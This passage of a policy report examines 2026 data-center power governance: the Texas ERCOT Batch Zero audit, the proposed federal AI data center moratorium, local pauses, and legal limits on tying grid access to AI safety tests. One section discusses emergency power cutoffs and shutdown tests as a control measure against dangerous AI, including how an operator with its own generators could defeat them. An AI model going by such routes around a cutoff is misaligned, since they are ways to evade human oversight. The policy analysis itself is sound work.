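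Abbott said that any project that failed to comply with the state's requirements "must be denied connection to the Texas grid". But he only asked for information on the five subjects and set no standards for projects to meet. A developer could comply by disclosing its plans, even if it intended to take a large tax break and draw its cooling water from a small town. Singapore's agencies demanded much more, requiring bidders to meet an efficiency minimum and then compete against one another.

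The legal basis for refusing a connection over these subjects is also uncertain. Abbott's announcement refers to state law only in general terms, and the disclosures required by Senate Bill 6 cover matters such as duplicate applications and backup generators. A developer refused a connection for withholding its water figures might therefore have had a good case against the state.

None of this slowed the pause. ERCOT announced in *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), on the afternoon of August 3, that it would not send out the classifications on time. The commission and ERCOT first discussed the order in public at an emergency meeting on August 14. Halting connections was much quicker than settling the terms for resuming them, as it had been in Ohio, where AEP Ohio stopped signing contracts at once but needed about 14 months to win approval for its tariff.

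### Which projects had to wait

ERCOT stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more for energization. Seventeen of these projects had finished every other step and were due to start before the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand would reach 6,608 MW after about five years of growth. If they grew evenly, the pause would have held back about 1,300 MW in the first year.

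Many other projects could carry on:

- Factories and other large loads that are not data centers or cryptocurrency mines could still get approval to start.
- Data centers between 25 and 75 MW could still connect through their local utilities. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of this size, totaling 8,766 MW.
- Facilities already running were unaffected, and sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process.

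A 74 MW data center could therefore open in October while a 75 MW one waited. Abbott had said that no data center project should move forward, but ERCOT let the smaller sites proceed, reasoning that they were not part of Batch Zero and so had no eligibility to verify.

The pause also threatened projects due to start in 2027. A project must be classified as base load before it can enter the quarterly stability check, and it must pass that check before receiving power. Another 23 large loads, with a combined demand of about 8.8 GW, were expected in or potentially eligible for the next two rounds. ERCOT asked the commission to let them in on a provisional classification so that they would not miss their start dates solely because of the audit.

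Within three days of the order, the research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 49.8 GW is more than seven times the demand of the 17 projects at the final step, so it must include many projects that were further from opening.

BloombergNEF's figures imply that the delay cost developers about $300,000 per megawatt. A data center ready to open on August 3 that had to wait until the commission's December 17 meeting would lose 136 days of revenue. At the hypothetical $10 million per megawatt per year used earlier for the cost of curtailment, that is $3.7 million per megawatt, about twelve times as much. The gap is plausible if most of the delayed projects were still being planned or built. Even the lower estimate of the cost of delay is six times the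 non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt that the commission dropped in September.

Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the commission that the joint study would also miss its deadline of April 9, 2027, and he could not give a new date. The delay pushed back ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and, with it, an assessment of the grid's reliability. ERCOT justified the delay by saying that a forecast based on verified projects would be more accurate. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) quotes an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies who thought the next Texas legislative session "could delay things further".

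### Two inquiries with different penalties

ERCOT divided the audit into two inquiries. The first checked whether projects met the entry rules for Batch Zero, and the second covered the governor's questions about the projects' wider effects.

| | Eligibility verification | Community-impact review |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to answer | All large loads provisionally in Batch Zero and not yet running | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines from 25 MW, not yet running |
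| Size | 250 to 300 projects, about 200 GW | 433 projects |
| Main subject | Whether the project is ready to build | The project's effects on the state and its neighbors |
| Penalty for not answering | Disqualification from Batch Zero | Identification in a confidential report |
| Report due | December 10, 2026 | December 10, 2026 |

The verification covered perhaps one in six projects in the queue. Those projects still represent 200 GW, more than twice ERCOT's record demand, so finding out how much of it is real would be valuable for planning.

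The process began on September 3, when ERCOT sent provisional classifications to utilities. Each utility then had two business days to tell a developer that ERCOT had moved its project from base load to studied load. A developer that disagreed had three business days to object, according to *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), a client note from the law firm Baker Botts. Some developers had submitted projects as already running that ERCOT thought did not qualify. They had 14 business days to submit new evidence under another category, and ERCOT still needed the commission's permission to accept it. Anyone who missed this deadline would have to wait for a future study, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026).

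ERCOT then sent developers detailed questionnaires, which they had to return with sworn statements. The evidence required depended on the project's category. The developer of an advanced project might have to confirm that it controlled the site, had ordered equipment with a wait of 18 months or more, and had binding contracts with its builders. ERCOT could ask for purchase orders, delivery schedules or bank statements as proof, and could inspect certain sites due to start before April 2027. It had to give developers a chance to explain any inconsistency before disqualifying them.

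This is a much tougher test than a $100,000 study fee. A speculator can pay the fee and sign a lease, but would struggle to produce a contract for a substation that nobody intends to build. False answers are also riskier when a company officer has sworn to them.

The community-impact review had much weaker enforcement. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reported that the governor had warned that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use or community impact. Under ERCOT's plan, however, a developer that ignored the review would only be listed in the confidential version of a report. ERCOT also made the end of the pause depend only on the eligibility verification. A data center of 25 to 75 MW had even less reason to respond, because it could connect during the pause.

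The commission could still decide to punish developers that did not respond, and few companies would want to risk that while waiting for approval. The number of blank questionnaires will therefore be the best measure of how well the governor's threat worked. ERCOT had not published either report by the first week of December, so it was not yet known how many projects had failed verification or how many developers had ignored the community questions.

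### How much of the checking was already planned

Before Abbott intervened, ERCOT had planned to verify Batch Zero projects. Seely told the commission that the order moved this work "to the front of the line", ahead of the joint study. ERCOT officials said they had planned spot checks on the 250 to 300 eligible projects and that the governor had added a few more requirements.

This is a good reason not to credit the order with everything the verification finds. If ERCOT disqualifies 50 projects for having no real site or customer, it might well have caught many of them without the order. Checking earlier still has some value, because if ERCOT divides scarce capacity among 300 projects and 50 turn out to be speculative, it has to redo part of the study and perhaps redesign some of the new lines. Gleeson, the commission's chairman, said the goal was "more certainty and confidence" in Batch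 Zero.

The order mainly added the halt to final approvals and the community-impact review. The halt gave ERCOT leverage over the projects with the most to lose, but these were also the least likely to be speculative. They had already passed every other stage, and some developers had presumably finished or nearly finished their buildings.

### What operators promised and what they published

Some companies responded within days. Patel (2026), in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*, reports that a growing group of operators had publicly committed to Abbott's standards by August 10. The group included Skybox Datacenters, based in Dallas, and Mara, an Austin bitcoin miner that also develops large data centers. Power companies meanwhile endorsed the Batch Zero framework.

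The quick response, unlike the long fight over Ohio's tariff, suggests that these operators saw little to gain from a public dispute with a governor who could delay their projects. But such a general commitment, like the White House pledge, is easy to make, and operators can make it without disclosing anything about a particular site.

ERCOT released the questions in its community-impact survey on September 18 (Weber 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). It later asked for permission to publish some of the answers, including each project's water use, electricity demand and noise levels (Foxhall 2026, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*).

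By December 3, the developers of only six of the 433 projects (1.4%) had agreed to public disclosure. Developers had to give the information to regulators but could refuse to let anyone else see it. Some said that revealing exact locations would be a security risk. In response, ERCOT dropped its plan to publish coordinates. It will now name only the county, for projects whose developers agree to disclosure. Skinner (2026), in *Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are being*, notes that residents elsewhere have been building their own online maps of proposed sites.

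More developers may agree to publication because ERCOT will now withhold the coordinates. But a county name will be of limited use to residents who want to know whether a data center will draw on the same aquifer as their well. Publication would have helped them more directly than any other part of the process, but it was also the part developers could refuse without affecting their connection. ERCOT's website was still requesting community-impact information on December 1, nine days before the report was due.

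The audit has so far given regulators more information than it has given the public. Using the answers to set limits on water use or noise would be a further step, probably one for the legislature.

### What ERCOT asked about AI

Neither the governor's five subjects nor ERCOT's eligibility criteria cover how a company trains or tests its AI models or protects them from theft. The only security requirement in the criteria is financial. It was developers who raised physical security, as a reason to keep their locations private.

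ERCOT came closest when it asked some developers to confirm that their project had an end-use customer, meaning a company that will take power at the site. A developer that plans to run the data center itself can prove this with a retail electricity contract. One that is building for someone else may have to show a binding contract with that customer. The question is grid-related because its purpose is to find projects that nobody has agreed to use.

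The answers could still help someone trying to work out where large AI systems are being trained, because they would identify the customer behind a site whose developer is little known. They would be less useful for a cloud company's own data center, because the company could name itself as the customer without identifying the AI developers that rent its chips. The governor's question about ownership could also miss those AI developers, since a company can train a model in a building it doesn't even partly own.

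## Proposals to tie power or construction to AI safety rules, 2026

Utilities and regulators have so far asked data centers about money, electricity and, in Texas, their effects on neighbors. In 2026, there were also a few proposals to use construction or power supply to influence AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centers until Congress regulates AI. An exploratory online post about AI safety suggested adding safety conditions to grid connections. Most others who wanted to restrict data centers that year, including voters in dozens of towns, were worried about electricity bills, pollution and local control.

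### From governing chips to governing electricity

The idea of regulating AI through its physical inputs began with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that computing hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which people can copy. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Suppliers can withhold chips from particular users, and regulators can count them, set a limit and check whether a company has exceeded it. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so a government needs to control only a few suppliers.

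Electricity for a large data center is detectable too, because a utility has to study the site and build equipment to connect a 100 MW facility to the grid. It is also excludable, meaning that access can be denied, as the Texas pause showed. A utility can measure megawatts more easily than a regulator can count chips.

Megawatts are a poor measure of computing. At the power levels in the London and Phoenix trials, 100 MW would run roughly 74,000 of the newer chips or 250,000 of the older ones, and the newer ones do more computing per watt. A meter reading doesn't show whether the chips are training a model, answering users or doing ordinary cloud work. Electricity supply is also much less concentrated than chip production, and a developer can build its own power plant.

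### A halt on construction until Congress acts

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on March 25, 2026. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The operative sections of the two bills match (U.S. Senate, 2026; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

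The sponsors' stated reasons are mostly about AI. The bill's findings list 16 statements or actions by technology leaders and researchers, on subjects such as mass unemployment and human extinction. Only one of the 16 mentions a data center's electricity use.

A site counts as an AI data center under the bill if it meets either of these tests:

- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".
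- It can draw more than 20 MW, and it has either liquid cooling or the ability to deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack (a cabinet of computers).

The bill doesn't define "at scale", so officials or courts would have to decide what it means. The equipment test is clearer but covers some computing unrelated to AI, such as a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting. *Powering AI*, Abreu's review of state policies, gives typical figures of 40 to 120 kW per rack for training and 10 to 40 kW for inference. A 20 kW threshold would therefore cover nearly all large training sites and many inference sites. Read literally, it would also cover an ordinary 25 MW cloud facility with a single rack that meets the threshold.

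Once the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building a covered site, or upgrade an existing one. Data centers already running could keep training and serving models. The bill doesn't specify whether replacing old chips with newer ones counts as an upgrade. If it doesn't count, developers could still add a good deal of computing power inside their existing buildings.

The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws covering three subjects:

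| Subject | What the laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | The federal government reviews and approves them before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
| Workers | Government policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in AI companies' wealth |
| New data centers | They do not raise utility bills or harm the environment, they receive no subsidies, they create union jobs, and affected communities can reject them |

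One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so the list is best understood as what the sponsors want in exchange for allowing construction.

The bill differs from a tariff because no company could satisfy it on its own. A developer that protected its models well and let outsiders test them would still be unable to build, just like one that did neither. The pressure would fall on the whole industry, which might support AI legislation in response but could also lobby for repeal.

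The safety condition also takes effect late in a model's development. It requires approval before a company releases a product, so the company could still train a dangerous model in an existing data center and use it internally.

The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering eleven kinds of information such as water use, noise, wages and subsidies, but not the models that a site trains or runs. The department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. These powers also cover information about the moratorium itself, so the department could probably find out whether a site runs AI at scale.

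Finally, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), the ban is meant to stop a global race. Few if any countries are likely to have laws that cover AI approval, wealth sharing and union jobs at data centers, so the ban would apply almost everywhere at first.

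### Local pauses and what voters objected to

By March 2026, more than 100 American communities had imposed moratoriums on data centers and 12 states were considering them, by the sponsors' count. On July 14, New York became the first state to adopt one. Its legislature had passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted by executive order instead, according to Hughes (2026), *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*.

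Hochul's order suspended state environmental permits for new "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year. WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, a copy of her press release, gives the main aims as protecting electricity customers and the environment and securing money for local communities. Hochul also planned to seek repeal of a sales tax exemption. None of these aims concerns AI safety.

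Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia called for a statewide moratorium in August after visiting the proposed site of an OpenAI data center. He would exempt projects that do not raise bills, pollute, or involve secret or overly generous deals. His conditions would have been the same for any large data center, not only one for a leading AI developer.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They supported some form of restriction or ban in all but one, according to Edwards (2026) in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a similar count from CNBC.

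Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control, land use and the economic impact of AI among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility costs and pollution. Of these concerns, only AI's economic impact is about the technology itself, and it is more about jobs than dangerous models.

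These results show strong opposition in the places that voted, but those places probably had more disputed projects than the rest of the country. Edwards reports a *Newsweek* analysis of the wider election in which the lawmakers most in favor of faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats. Republicans did badly overall that night, so some of those lawmakers would probably have lost anyway.

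State legislators have mostly shared the voters' priorities. Abreu reports that they introduced more than 200 bills on data centers in 2025 and about 300 in the first six weeks of 2026. Most would restrict the industry in areas such as household utility bills, clean energy, siting, water and the interconnection queue.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez gain allies for regulating AI by combining these popular concerns with AI safety. But much narrower rules may satisfy a town that objects to noise or a household that objects to its bill, and either would then have less reason to support a halt until Congress regulates AI.

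### Prospects in the new Congress

When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that it was unlikely to advance and that most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium.

Its prospects improved in June, when Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey endorsed a national pause. Pallone is the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles energy law. But the idea won little support from his colleagues, according to Siegel and Portuondo (2026) in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, distanced himself from it.

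By late July, Pallone was using a possible moratorium as a threat. He told Siegel (2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*) that he would first pursue pollution rules, siting standards and protections for electricity customers. His staff had met Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies to discuss energy, the environment and community relations. If the threat works, it will probably win concessions on those subjects rather than on AI safety.

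In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called on Congress to pass the moratorium. The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that sets the terms for House debates, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

A moratorium has some Republican support too. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his party to adopt one before it lost its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, remained firmly opposed, according to Patteson and Merino's *Daily on Energy* (2026).

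The current bill expires with this Congress. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone would probably introduce a similar bill in the next Congress, but that it was unclear how far it would get. President Trump supports building data centers and would probably veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Laws about costs have a much better chance, though Democrats and Republicans disagree about how strict they should be:

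- The Ratepayer Protection Act would require states to consider making data centers pay for the infrastructure that serves them. Pallone's committee approved it unanimously in July. Senate Democrats later blocked it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless".
- The GRID Savings Act would make data centers of at least 150 MW cover the grid costs associated with them.
- The GRID Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would bar new data centers of at least 20 MW from connecting to the grid, so they would need their own power.

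The GRID Act would protect household bills more directly than any tariff, but it would give up leverage because a utility cannot withhold a connection from a data center that is already forbidden to connect.

Schumer said in July that his party wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had not said "Don't build data centers". After the election, he backed another data center bill on affordability grounds, according to the critical newsletter *This Is Chuck Schumer’s Flimsy Excuse for Supporting Data Center Bill* (Jones, 2026).

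### Safety conditions in a grid connection

The exploratory post instead considers keeping construction legal but requiring large AI data centers to meet safety conditions to get or expand their power supply. It recommends studying this idea before adopting any particular policy, and it offers no test of whether the conditions would work.

People can copy software and move it abroad, but a data center drawing hundreds of megawatts stays where it is and needs land, cooling, transformers and official approval. The argument is that the approval process could therefore collect information before a dangerous AI system was running and create duties that remained in force afterward.

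A power cutoff would be one safeguard among several. If a software safeguard fails one time in ten, a power cutoff fails half the time, and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in twenty, so even this unreliable cutoff halves the risk. The benefit would be smaller if the same thing defeated both safeguards, for example an operator that hid what it was doing and had its own generators.

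The suggested disclosures include:

- who owns and operates the site, and who its largest computing customers are
- whether it will train the most capable models, serve them to users, or do ordinary cloud or military work
- what security standards protect it
- how the operator would shut it down in an emergency, and whether backup generators could keep it running after a cutoff

A developer that gave incomplete answers might wait longer, receive only non-firm service or lose the right to expand. A specialist agency, rather than the utility, would judge whether a model was safe and send the utility its approval, much as an inspector may have to approve a building's wiring before the utility turns on the power.

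Hydro-Québec, a Canadian public utility, already sets some terms according to the type of computing. It has a separate rate for businesses that use at least 50 kW for cryptocurrency mining, and can make them cut demand to 5% of their recent peak for up to 300 hours a year. A customer that hides its mining can face different connection costs if the utility finds out within five years. This is a useful precedent for asking customers what their computers do, but mining is easier to identify than a particular kind of AI work because miners mostly use specialized machines, while the same AI chips can often switch between training and serving models.

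Regulators also have a good grid-related reason to ask about AI work. Abreu, citing earlier research, notes that data center operators generally do not tell utilities what kinds of work they run, what hardware they have or how heavily they use it. Grid planners therefore cannot tell how much demand a site could cut. A commission could ask what share of a site's power goes to training, which an operator can often pause, and what share goes to serving users. The answers would help the grid operator plan for emergencies and show regulators where large-scale training takes place, but they would not indicate how dangerous a model was.

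The post's most ambitious proposal is legal authority to cut power to specific AI facilities in an emergency, such as a large AI-driven cyberattack. A shutdown might give investigators time to work out what was happening. But it might also disrupt a hospital or bank that used the same building, and officials could abuse the authority for political ends. The post acknowledges these dangers and proposes clear triggers, time limits and later review. A disclosure rule would be much easier to try first, because an error on a form would do less damage than cutting power by mistake.

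### What advocacy groups asked for

In December 2025, the consumer group Public Citizen published *Reining in Big Tech*, a guide for policymakers by Noel and Pazik. It makes eleven recommendations to states and local governments and six to Congress. The guide recommends that governments consider pausing new projects until basic protections are in place, and that they publish each project's operator, subsidies, water use and energy use at least 90 days before issuing a permit. It would also require renewable power, unpaid cuts in demand during emergencies, and bonds to pay for cleaning up abandoned sites.

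Only one of their recommendations concerns what the AI is used for. Operators would have to disclose whether they sell AI tools to fossil fuel companies to help them expand production. The concern is climate change, but the form of the rule is relevant to AI governance because it would make a company reveal who uses its AI, and for what purpose, before a government considers its data center.

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, makes similar proposals on energy. Data centers would publish their electricity use monthly and face real penalties for exceeding the amount in their "will serve" letter, the utility's written commitment to supply them. FERC would require cuts in demand during emergencies and keep a national database of proposed data centers. None of these energy proposals concerns how companies build or test AI.

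AI Now also proposes banning nondisclosure agreements from utility proceedings. If a ban proved impossible, developers that used such agreements would lose access to interconnection queues or special rates. Like Texas's questions about noise and tax breaks, this would use the queue to get information for the public as well as the grid operator.

### What a utility could check

A condition is of little use if nobody can tell whether a data center meets it. The proposals vary greatly in this respect:

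| Condition | Mainly concerns | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the agreed number of megawatts | Grid | Meter |
| Cut demand when ordered | Grid | Meter |
| Disclose ownership and subsidies | Communities | Documents and sworn statements |
| Disclose the largest computing customers | AI | Contracts |
| Disclose whether the site trains or serves models | Grid and AI | Sworn statements, with the meter as a clue |
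| Report rack power and cooling type | Type of computing | Building plans and inspection |
| Maintain a way to shut the site down | Grid and AI | Inspection and a test |
| Protect models against theft | AI | Specialist security audit |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | AI | Specialist evaluation |

The meter data a utility already has may offer some evidence of what a data center's computers are doing. Training tends to draw power more predictably over long periods, while demand from inference varies with use. But many sites do both, and batteries can smooth out the differences, so meter data could at most cast doubt on what an operator says it is running.

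A regulator can learn more from documents such as the contracts ERCOT requested in its audit. But to identify the AI developers that rent a cloud company's chips, the regulator would need that company's customer records, which utilities do not normally see.

Inspectors could check the equipment without knowing much about AI. They could read a rack's power rating, follow the cables from the backup generators and open a breaker to see whether the computers stop. A shutdown test is probably the most practical AI safety condition, because grid operators in places like Texas already want large sites to be able to disconnect.

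An electricity regulator has no staff who can judge a company's cybersecurity or its tests for dangerous abilities. It could check only that a competent agency had issued a certificate, so a safety condition would be no better than that agency's work. A certificate issued at connection would soon be out of date, because a data center can operate for decades, and one that connects in 2028 will run models that do not exist yet. Any serious safety condition would therefore need repeated checks after connection.

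### The case against

Hughes and Chayes (2026) report in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* that business groups warned the pause could hurt the state's economy. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected investment at $10 billion. Developers can move some of that money to other states, but under a national halt they could not build anywhere in the country.

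A halt would also delay services that people want. Existing sites could take on some of the work, probably at higher prices. The federal bill makes no exception for medicine or scientific research, and it would protect the companies that already have the most computing power from new competitors.

Opponents' other main argument is about China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag", and the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed, Daly reports. The bill's findings unintentionally support part of this objection. They quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as favoring a pause or slowdown if other countries joined in, but the bill would stop American construction whether or not they did. Its export ban would keep American hardware out of most foreign AI data centers but could not stop China from using chips it makes itself.

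The longer the halt lasted, the more ground the United States would lose. New York's pause ends within a year, but the federal one has no time limit and would end only after Congress passed laws on AI approval, jobs and wealth, which it might debate for years. This is a serious weakness in the bill, even for someone who shares its aims.

Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek that a national moratorium would be "a blunt and economically costly response". He favors making developers pay the extra costs they impose on the grid. That would address the complaint about electricity bills but do nothing about dangerous AI.

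These objections are much weaker against disclosure or a shutdown test, which a developer could complete while the utility studied its connection. Companies would more likely object that the information was secret. Very few Texas developers have agreed to publish their audit answers, so a rule about customers or security would probably have to let regulators keep the details confidential.

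## What limits the use of power access to govern AI

American regulators probably could not make AI safety tests a condition of electricity supply under current law. A legislature could give them that power, but developers would still weigh the cost of the tests against that of getting electricity some other way. On illustrative figures, the developer of a 1 GW site would accept yearly audits but reject a rule that idled its chips for one month a year.

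### What a power regulator may do in the public interest

The main obstacle in federal law is the Supreme Court's *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), a case about discrimination in hiring. In 1972, the NAACP and several other groups petitioned the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to hear workers' complaints of discrimination and to make the companies it regulated adopt affirmative action programs. The commission refused, saying that its statutes concerned economic regulation and had too little connection with hiring. According to the Supreme Court transcript, its lawyer told the justices that the commission had considered whether economic regulation could serve as an "enforcement strategy" and concluded that it could not.

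The commission's statutes referred to the "public interest", and the NAACP argued that this included ending discrimination. The Court held, without dissent, that the phrase was "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare". It takes its meaning from the statute's purposes, which here were mainly plentiful supplies of energy at reasonable prices.

The commission could still consider discrimination that raised rates. Suppose a utility refuses to hire a qualified worker, pays someone else $100,000 to do the job, and later owes the first worker $100,000 in back pay. It has paid twice for the same work, so the commission should not let it recover the second payment from customers. Justice Lewis Powell added that the commission should ignore costs that nobody could measure, such as the inefficiency of workers demoralized by discrimination.

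### Why AI safety tests would probably fail the same test

If FERC required every large data center to show that its models could not help someone make a biological weapon, the rule might prevent an attack, but it would not make electricity cheaper or more plentiful. FERC could argue that an AI-driven catastrophe would also damage the grid, but that damage is close to the speculative costs Powell wanted to exclude. The rule would also reach further than the one the NAACP wanted, because it would usually apply to customers of the regulated companies rather than to the companies themselves.

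FERC would have a better case for testing the software that controls a data center's demand. If an intruder or a faulty AI agent could switch off 1 GW at once, the grid might become unstable. In 2005, Congress gave FERC authority over reliability standards for users of the high-voltage grid, including cybersecurity standards. A test for this purpose would cover the systems that can disturb the grid but almost nothing else an AI company builds.

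The Court gave an example of how a link to the statute can justify a wider rule. It said the Federal Communications Commission's rules on broadcasters' hiring practices were justified because the agency had to ensure that programs reflected the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups. Nobody had made a comparable argument about producing energy.

The ruling interprets federal statutes, so it does not bind a state commission applying its own state's law, but many state judges would probably find its reasoning persuasive. Ohio's commission gave only electricity-related reasons for singling out data centers, and Ireland's regulator independently doubted that it could require data centers to reduce their emissions. A commission that ordered AI tests under a general duty to serve the public interest would take a large legal risk, and developers could ask a court to suspend the order during the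 case.

### What an express law would change

The Court also said that Congress "clearly could" have told the commission to fight discrimination. A legislature can likewise add AI safety to a power regulator's duties. In Texas, for example, conditions on a data center that shares a power plant's connection must be "necessary to maintain system reliability". Adding "or to prevent serious harm from AI systems" to that rule would remove the main legal objection to a safety condition.

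A clear statute would also help utilities defend against claims of undue discrimination. Without one, a utility probably could not supply one AI company and refuse another because of the second company's safety record. A specific state law normally prevails over the same state's general ban on discrimination, so legislators could tell utilities to treat the two companies differently.

States could not set aside the federal ban on undue discrimination, which covers transmission and wholesale rates. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off some data centers first, partly because it might be discriminatory, even though the plan was meant to deal with electricity shortages. A state would therefore face less legal risk if it attached safety conditions to retail supply, which it regulates, than to the use of interstate lines.

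Chief Justice Warren Burger warned in his separate opinion in the NAACP case that a second layer of regulation could lead to conflict, because Congress had already given another agency the job of fighting employment discrimination. A legislature that wants AI safety tests could similarly create an AI agency and let it fine companies directly. The reason to involve a utility would be faster enforcement. A company can keep operating for years while it contests a fine, but a data center without a connection cannot use grid power in the meantime. The Texas pause took effect the day the governor ordered it.

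### Federal pressure on state AI laws

A state that passed such a law might then have to defend it against the federal government. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It created several kinds of pressure on states:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.
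- The Commerce Department would say when states with restrictive AI laws might lose certain federal broadband funds, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
- White House advisers would draft a federal law to override state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes this task and the funding conditions.

The order does not itself repeal or suspend any state law, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. It also directs the advisers not to propose overriding lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

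An ordinary large-load tariff fits that exemption easily. A rule that gives a data center power only if its operator tests its models is a harder case, because it applies to infrastructure but is meant to change how companies develop AI. The Center for American Progress's *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* argues that the order breaks the administration's promise to exempt data center laws. The exemption's wording gives that criticism some support, because it limits what the advisers may propose to Congress but does not stop Congress from going further or the task force from suing.

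The results in court have been mixed. The Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the law by July 2026, yet a new federal proposal still named it as a target.

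The department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, and xAI appealed the same day. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and failure to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The decision therefore gives other states little guidance on xAI's main argument, that the ban violates freedom of speech.

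Congress could restrict states far more than the executive order does. A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) attributes the draft to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and reports a safety group's complaint that it does too little about advanced AI. The ban would probably cover a state rule that ties power access to model testing, but it would not cover a minimum demand charge.

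In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it passed, states would lose most of their power to set safety conditions, but there would also be less need for those conditions. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so states could still enforce their AI laws unless a court stopped them.

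### The cheapest alternative

Even a lawful condition works only if developers accept it. A simple rule predicts when they will:

accept if cost of the condition < lowest of (cost of waiting, cost of generating on site, cost of moving)

The main input is the value of getting power a month earlier, and estimates vary widely. BloombergNEF's warning about the Texas audit implied a cost of up to $300 million per gigawatt for the whole delay. If that delay was the 136 days assumed earlier, each month would cost a 1 GW site up to about $67 million. That average includes many projects that were far from opening. A finished 1 GW site earning the hypothetical $10 million per megawatt per year used earlier would lose $833 million a month in revenue.

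Either figure can justify expensive electricity. A 1 GW site running at 80% of its peak uses about 584,000 MWh a month. The developer would make more money by generating its own power than by waiting if the extra cost were below about $115 per MWh on the lower figure, or $1,400 per MWh on the higher one. Even $115 is about three times the average wholesale price in the model of Texas with 38.9 GW of data centers.

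Suppose a state will connect the site immediately, but only if the developer accepts a safety condition. The developer thinks the state might drop the condition in two years. The developer could also move to another state and lose six months, or run the site on its own gas plant for ten years at an extra $50 per MWh. These three assumptions are illustrative, and the totals ignore interest.

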